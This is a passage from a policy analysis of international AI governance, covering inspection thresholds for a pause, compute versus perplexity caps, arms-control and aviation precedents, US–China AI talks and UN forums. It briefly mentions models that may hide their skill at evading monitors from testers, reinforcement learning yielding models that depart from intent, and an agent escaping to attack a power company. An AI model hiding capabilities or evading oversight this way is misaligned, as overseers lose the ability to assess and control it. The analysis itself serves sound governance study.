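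This is lower than the 50 percent that a 2-point fine required, because the cheat loses 3 points when the pause ends. Several weak checks could reach it together. Six checks that each had a 7 percent chance of catching a violation would have a 35 percent chance of catching it between them, if they failed independently.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, got almost the same threshold, 32 percent, from a more detailed model of two countries with assumed payoffs. But at that threshold, a country that cheated would still succeed 68 percent of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting that chance to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, which is over three times as much as either country in the model would pay for.

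The one-third rule also leaves the side that complies at risk. If A cheats and inspectors have a one-in-three chance of noticing, B averages a third of a point, compared with 1 point in an open race. That chance of detection deters a rival that calculates as the example assumes, but it gives little protection against one that cheats anyway.

The threshold also rises with the value of racing alone. If that were 10 points instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch cheating 78 percent of the time. False alarms raise the threshold too. If inspectors wrongly accused an honest developer 10 percent of the time, and each accusation ended the pause, keeping the agreement would be worth only 2.8 points, and *p* would have to be above 40 percent.

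Detection must also come early enough for the other side to respond, and Gan found that the time available shrinks during a pause. Both countries in the model stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later has more computing power. A country six months behind the leader needs 12 months to catch up if it starts in secret when the pause begins, but less than six months if it starts two years later. Inspectors therefore have to detect a secret programme sooner, which costs more, and after about 19 months the agreement is no longer worth the cost of monitoring it. Halving that cost extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

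These dates depend on invented payoffs and costs. The model also assumes that every finding is true and that both governments accept it. In practice, inspectors might find only an unexplained rise in electricity use, and the government under inspection might deny any violation.

### What the agreement would limit

Computing power is the easiest thing to limit because inspectors can count chips, but better algorithms steadily weaken such a limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that a cap on training compute would not stop progress, since developers would keep improving their data and methods. If a new method needed only a quarter of the operations to produce an equally capable model, the hidden site with 10,000 chips could train one in ten weeks instead of nine and a half months. Governments would have to lower the cap to keep the same level of safety,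 and inspectors would have to look for smaller sites, which are harder to find.

According to company figures reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That would put them below the threshold in California's law. The proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set their strict caps at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference.

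Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. Inspecting a few hundred large data centres requires much less surveillance, but a falling cap would push inspectors towards such a regime.

By November 2026 Altman and Brockman were proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and loosen them only as safeguards improve. They suggested perplexity as the measure, which their chief scientist had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). A language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability it gave to the word or fragment that actually came next. Perplexity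 is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity measures how accurately a model predicts text, so it can capture gains from better algorithms that a cap on computing power would miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

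Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Both scientists had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter by AI company staff, so they agreed on the aim and disagreed about whether to use loss as the limit.

Kaplan first objects that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. Lorica (2026) noted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped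 GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

The second objection is that a company could very easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Kaplan also expects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents, 凤凰网 reported.

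In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that open models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree that companies could game the measure. Their extreme example is a model that can never produce the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity however capable it was. Auditors would spot that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read a company's training code and data. Checking a perplexity limit would therefore expose more secrets than counting chips. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without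 using them, and that AI would then improve very quickly if the limit ended or someone stole the discoveries. They would still adopt the limit as a first standard that companies could improve, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. Altman and Brockman did not say who would check compliance, where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the danger but harder for a rival government to check. A model that is good at evading monitors may hide that skill from testers. METR needed confidential data to estimate the speed-up at Anthropic, and its estimate was still very uncertain.

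### Nuclear inspections as a precedent

IAEA inspectors compare a country's records of nuclear material with what they find on site, and they use cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. An AI inspectorate could do something similar with chips, which, like nuclear material, are scarce, valuable and hard to make. But checking declared sites isn't enough. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA inspected the country's declared facilities. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement that gives its inspectors wider access.

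Nuclear inspection is a poor model for AI because AI is harder to measure. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount has changed little in decades, while the number of chips needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Measuring nuclear material can also show what it is for. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, which revealed little else, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). No similar instrument can show whether a model is dangerous, and chips used to run a chatbot can be switched to training a frontier model the next day.

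The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have given up nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty let it inspect only the civilian sites they choose. An AI agreement would instead have to put the leading countries under the closest inspection. The missile treaty is a better model because it let American and Soviet inspectors onto each other's missile sites. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) also cites this precedent.

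Inspectors also cannot punish anyone. Baker and colleagues explain that the IAEA reports apparent violations to governments, chiefly through the Security Council. If the United States or China were suspected of violating an AI agreement, it could veto the Council's response. The other country's main remedy would be to leave the agreement and resume development. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken that long.

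### Aviation safety as a precedent

Guterres has named aviation as a model for holding AI developers to account. Since 1999 the UN's aviation agency has audited how well each government oversees its own airlines and manufacturers. An AI body could likewise check whether a national regulator had enough staff, legal powers and sound tests, without inspecting any AI models. This would expose few secrets and fit his requests for common testing and incident reporting.

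But aviation regulators mostly share a goal. No country gains a decisive advantage by secretly flying unsafe aircraft, and a crash is hard to hide. A country could gain a great deal from a secret AI model, and outsiders might not notice. Airliners also change slowly after approval, while a developer can alter a model's behaviour within days.

Even in aviation, checks depend on honest information from the manufacturer. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the American regulator about 737 MAX software that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people. The regulator had legal power over Boeing and decades of experience. International auditors of AI regulators would have neither at first, and even if China's regulator did well in an audit, the United States would not know from the result whether the Chinese government was training a model somewhere else.

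## Whether rival powers can cooperate on AI risk, and in which forum

The United States and the Soviet Union began with agreements that needed hardly any inspection. This precedent is the most useful part of Guterres's comparison with the Cold War, because inspectors cannot yet check many of the limits an AI agreement might set.

### What the Cold War rivals agreed

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took almost twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Eight months later the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link. This required little trust because neither side had to give up any weapons.

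In August 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union joined Britain in banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Earlier talks on a complete ban had stalled over how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow on its territory. The negotiators left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad, and finished the text in less than two weeks. The American and Soviet governments also wanted to end the fallout reaching their own citizens. The treaty did little to slow the arms race, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before.

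The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972. By then the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers, and each side had satellites that could count the other's launchers. The agreement froze the number of launchers but not warheads, so both countries put more warheads on each missile.

Rough nuclear parity helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree on missile limits, but their earlier steps did not require it. In 1963 the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union and still wanted a hotline. Trump's belief that the United States has a large lead in AI may make him wary of a cap on development, but it is no reason to avoid talks about accidents.

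### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

President Kennedy could stop American nuclear tests with an order because the government owned the bombs. Companies own most frontier AI, so a president who promised China a slower pace would need a law, or a power such as export controls, to make the companies comply. An AI hotline would also be of little use unless companies had to report accidents to their own government quickly.

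A pause in frontier AI development would meet much stronger commercial opposition than the end of atmospheric nuclear testing did. Ending those tests did not take away any industry's main product, whereas companies sell frontier AI to customers around the world, and investors have paid for data centres because they expect better models.

Nine years passed between the US-Soviet hotline and the first missile limits. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every four to seven months, it would double 15 to 27 times in nine years. The trend may not last, but negotiators would still risk writing rules for systems that are obsolete by the time the rules take effect.

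It is also less clear which AI incidents countries should report. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. Their diplomats could describe the trigger in one sentence, but AI has no equivalent of a nuclear explosion. A rule based on damage would miss incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and requiring countries to report every unauthorised action could produce thousands of reports.

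Rival powers share an interest in keeping AI systems under control, which makes cooperation easier. A government gains nothing when its own system escapes control, and it cannot count on being safe when a rival's does. The Cold War rivals had a similar shared interest in preventing accidental nuclear war, one of the first dangers on which they cooperated. Agreement is harder on military uses of AI, where one side can gain at the other's expense.

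### US–China talks on AI

The United States and China reached an understanding in 2024 that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to the South China Morning Post. China raised AI again when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but no talks had followed by early May 2026, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. In February 2026, 35 states accepted a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, but neither the United States nor China signed it, according to a RealClearWire opinion article (2026).

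Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). The centre, at Tsinghua University, has held unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019. Such meetings let specialists try out ideas before officials commit to them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* argued that engaging China on shared risks serves American interests. Its contributors had focused their own unofficial talks on loss of control over AI.

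Xi skipped the UN General Assembly in September, Slodkowski reported, but began a state visit to Washington the day after Guterres's address. During the visit the two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, and on a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to a Chinese foreign ministry statement reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

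ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely but differ slightly on timing, with the White House promising the next exchange "by" November and China "in" November. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but the Chinese text calls it AI. A bigger problem, Berkowitz noted, is that neither government explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each would have to tell the other.

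On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

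Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that chose its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work.

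| Point | Basis | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Written statements by both governments | Agenda and participants |
| Channel for AI incidents | Written statements by both governments | Which incidents count and what each side must disclose |
| Military crisis communications | Written statements; China's mentions a memorandum | Whether it will cover AI |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's account in an interview | Which decisions, and how anyone would check |
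| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks | What they are |
| AI always under human control | China's account of the talks | Whether the United States accepted the wording |

The incident channel is the most useful of these. If an American company's agent escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick message could explain what had happened and help engineers block the agent, provided the company had told Washington. Someone in Beijing would also have to answer, and in February 2023 China declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

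Bessent told CNBC that competition would not affect the military agreement, while arguing that American companies had to keep their lead. The Cold War record suggests that rivals can cooperate while competing. But chip controls are part of this competition, and China could make their removal a condition for further cooperation on safety. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

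### Comparing the forums

Governments have at least six places to continue this work.

| Forum | Members | Speed | Legal force | Access to leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN | 193 states | Usually years | Assembly texts are recommendations; treaties bind states that ratify them | None of its own |
| Direct US–China talks | Two | Weeks or months if both leaders want a result | Political promises so far | Through each government's power over its companies |
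| G20 under Britain in 2027 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | One year per presidency | None | Through member governments |
| AI summits | Vary with the host | About one a year | None | Company leaders attend and make voluntary promises |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Founded by nine countries and the EU; not China | Months for a joint test | None | Some members test models by agreement with developers |
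| Council of Europe convention | Europeans and others, including the United States as a signatory; not China | About two years to negotiate | Binding on states that ratify it, once in force | Through each state's own laws |

Direct talks between the United States and China could do the most to control the pace of AI development, because the two governments have authority over most frontier developers. But such talks depend on the relationship between two leaders and give the other 191 UN members no say.

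The G20 includes both rivals, and its members endorsed a set of non-binding AI principles in 2019, during Trump's first term. A better model for Britain's presidency is the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created in 2009 after the banking crisis. Regulators on the board agree on financial standards and review one another's progress, and each country then puts the standards into its own law. Britain could propose a similar board for frontier AI, but the G20 decides by consensus, so the United States could block it.

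The AI summits have had mixed results. The United States and China signed the same declaration at Bletchley Park in 2023, but the United States and Britain refused to sign the one in Paris in 2025. Having company leaders attend helps to win promises from them, as in Seoul, but each host chooses a new agenda and may not check whether companies kept their promises.

The safety institutes are better suited to writing common tests. Their staff have tested the same models in several languages and compared results, which reveals differences in method that diplomats would miss. China set up an AI safety association in 2025, and it could run a joint test with the institutes even if their governments have not settled larger disputes.

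The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it when it opened for signature in September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed. It takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, but none did so in the first year.

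Even in force, the convention would do little about Guterres's main concerns. It exempts national security and most research before a system's release, and it lets each party choose how to address risks from private companies. It can protect people from a discriminatory government system, for example, but it does not give inspectors access to unreleased frontier models.

These forums could also work in sequence. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva, and the General Assembly endorsed the final text the next year. Washington and Beijing could similarly define a serious AI incident, ask technical institutes to refine the definition, and then bring it to the UN. Other countries would have good reason to insist on real changes, since the nuclear treaty favoured countries that already had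 nuclear weapons.

### Whether a UN framework without the United States is worth having

Trump has rejected global governance of AI, so other governments may have to decide whether to proceed without the United States. A framework that excluded it would do little to slow AI development. Fallout dropped sharply after the 1963 test ban because the two countries that had done most of the testing stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China stayed out of the ban and continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and 1980 respectively. An AI framework without the United States, by contrast, would leave out the country with by far the most AI computing power, and China would be unlikely to slow down while its main rival continued.

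Independent oversight would have the same gap, because UN evaluators could be sure of testing only American models already on sale. A certificate based on such limited access might give governments false confidence. The Trump administration might also treat the framework as a bloc aimed at American companies and retaliate with tariffs, as it did against Brazil.

Incident reporting depends less on the United States, because victims can report too. If Australia, Kenya and Brazil each recorded attacks by AI agents in the same format, investigators could spot a pattern even if the developer disclosed nothing. Investigators would miss incidents inside companies, but governments would know more than they do now.

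Common tests could also influence American companies through foreign markets. If the EU, India, Brazil and Japan required the same test, a company might run it once for every model rather than maintain separate versions. It could instead withhold its best model from those countries, so the requirement would work only if the test cost less than the lost sales.

The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests offers some encouragement. It has never taken effect, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, but its monitoring network of more than 300 stations still works and detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. However, the United States helps pay for the network, so the example is better evidence that such a system can work with a major power's limited participation than that it can work with none.

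American policy could also change. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on building AI capacity, both without a vote. Each country supported the other's resolution. A later administration, or this one after a serious accident, could join a framework more quickly if definitions and tests already existed.

A framework without the United States seems worth having if governments start with incident reports, common tests and help for poorer countries, and leave room for American companies and scientists to take part. They should not present it as a way to control the pace of frontier AI. A binding cap accepted only by countries behind the frontier would restrict those countries without much reducing the main danger.

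### The UN's money

Slodkowski reported that the United States has slashed its funding for the UN. It is supposed to pay 22 percent of the regular budget, and China about 20 percent. In January 2026 Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse" because members had not paid their dues. The General Assembly approved a budget of $3.45 billion for the year, with thousands fewer posts than in 2025.

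The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue cost little because the Panel's experts keep their regular jobs and the UN lends staff to both. A body that tested frontier models would need well-paid engineers and a lot of computing power. Britain's AI Security Institute costs about £66 million a year, equal to roughly 2.5 percent of the UN's regular budget. Member states could afford that together, but the UN would be asking for it while cutting jobs elsewhere.

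Governments or foundations could voluntarily fund a large UN laboratory, but a donor can withdraw its money after an unwelcome finding. Funding from AI companies would create an even clearer conflict of interest. A compulsory fee on frontier developers would be more secure, but it would require national laws, and American companies would pay only if Congress passed one. For the next few years, a network of national institutes that share results through the UN is more realistic than a large UN laboratory.

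### The choice of Guterres's successor

It is also unclear who will lead the UN in January. The Security Council recommends a candidate, and the General Assembly appoints the secretary-general. The Straits Times' *Nusseibeh gains ground but UN chief race remains deadlocked* (2026) explained that the Council's usual rule applies, so a candidate needs nine votes and no veto.

The Council's tenth informal poll, on 30 November, produced no winner. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development body, had 11 votes in favour and four against, but two of the four came from permanent members. The Emirati diplomat Lana Nusseibeh had eight in favour and five against, only one of them from a permanent member. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported these figures on 4 December. Because the ballots are secret, the results do not show which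 powers objected or whether AI was a factor.

Grynspan and Nusseibeh both have some record on AI. In 2025, when her agency published a report on unequal access to AI, Grynspan called for stronger international cooperation so that countries could shape a global AI framework together. That fits Guterres's aim of including every country, though she emphasised development more than loss of control. Nusseibeh was the Emirati ambassador in December 2023, when her country and Albania hosted an informal Council meeting on AI, hate speech and disinformation. The United Arab Emirates is building a very large AI data centre with American partners, so its government has more at stake in American technology than that of Costa Rica, Grynspan's country.

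Neither record commits a future Secretary-General to Guterres's one-year deadline. The selection process may also favour cautious candidates, because the United States and China can each veto anyone who seems likely to press them too hard.

The UN Charter does not say what happens if the Security Council fails to agree on a successor to Guterres, according to *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* (Massoud, 2026). Officials have been preparing for an acting chief or an extension of Guterres's term, according to *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (The Straits Times, 2026). The General Assembly granted such an extension in 1950, giving the first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, three more years after the Soviet Union vetoed his reappointment. The Soviet government then refused to recognise him, and he announced his resignation in 1952.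 A Secretary-General whom a great power rejects would have little chance of getting rival powers to cooperate on AI.

Ambassadors run the consultations before the May 2027 Dialogue, so a vacancy in the secretary-general's office would not stop them. But a caretaker would have less authority to raise money, call presidents or urge governments to meet a deadline that someone else had set. Guterres told reporters in the first week of December that it was "absolutely essential" to choose a successor as quickly as possible.
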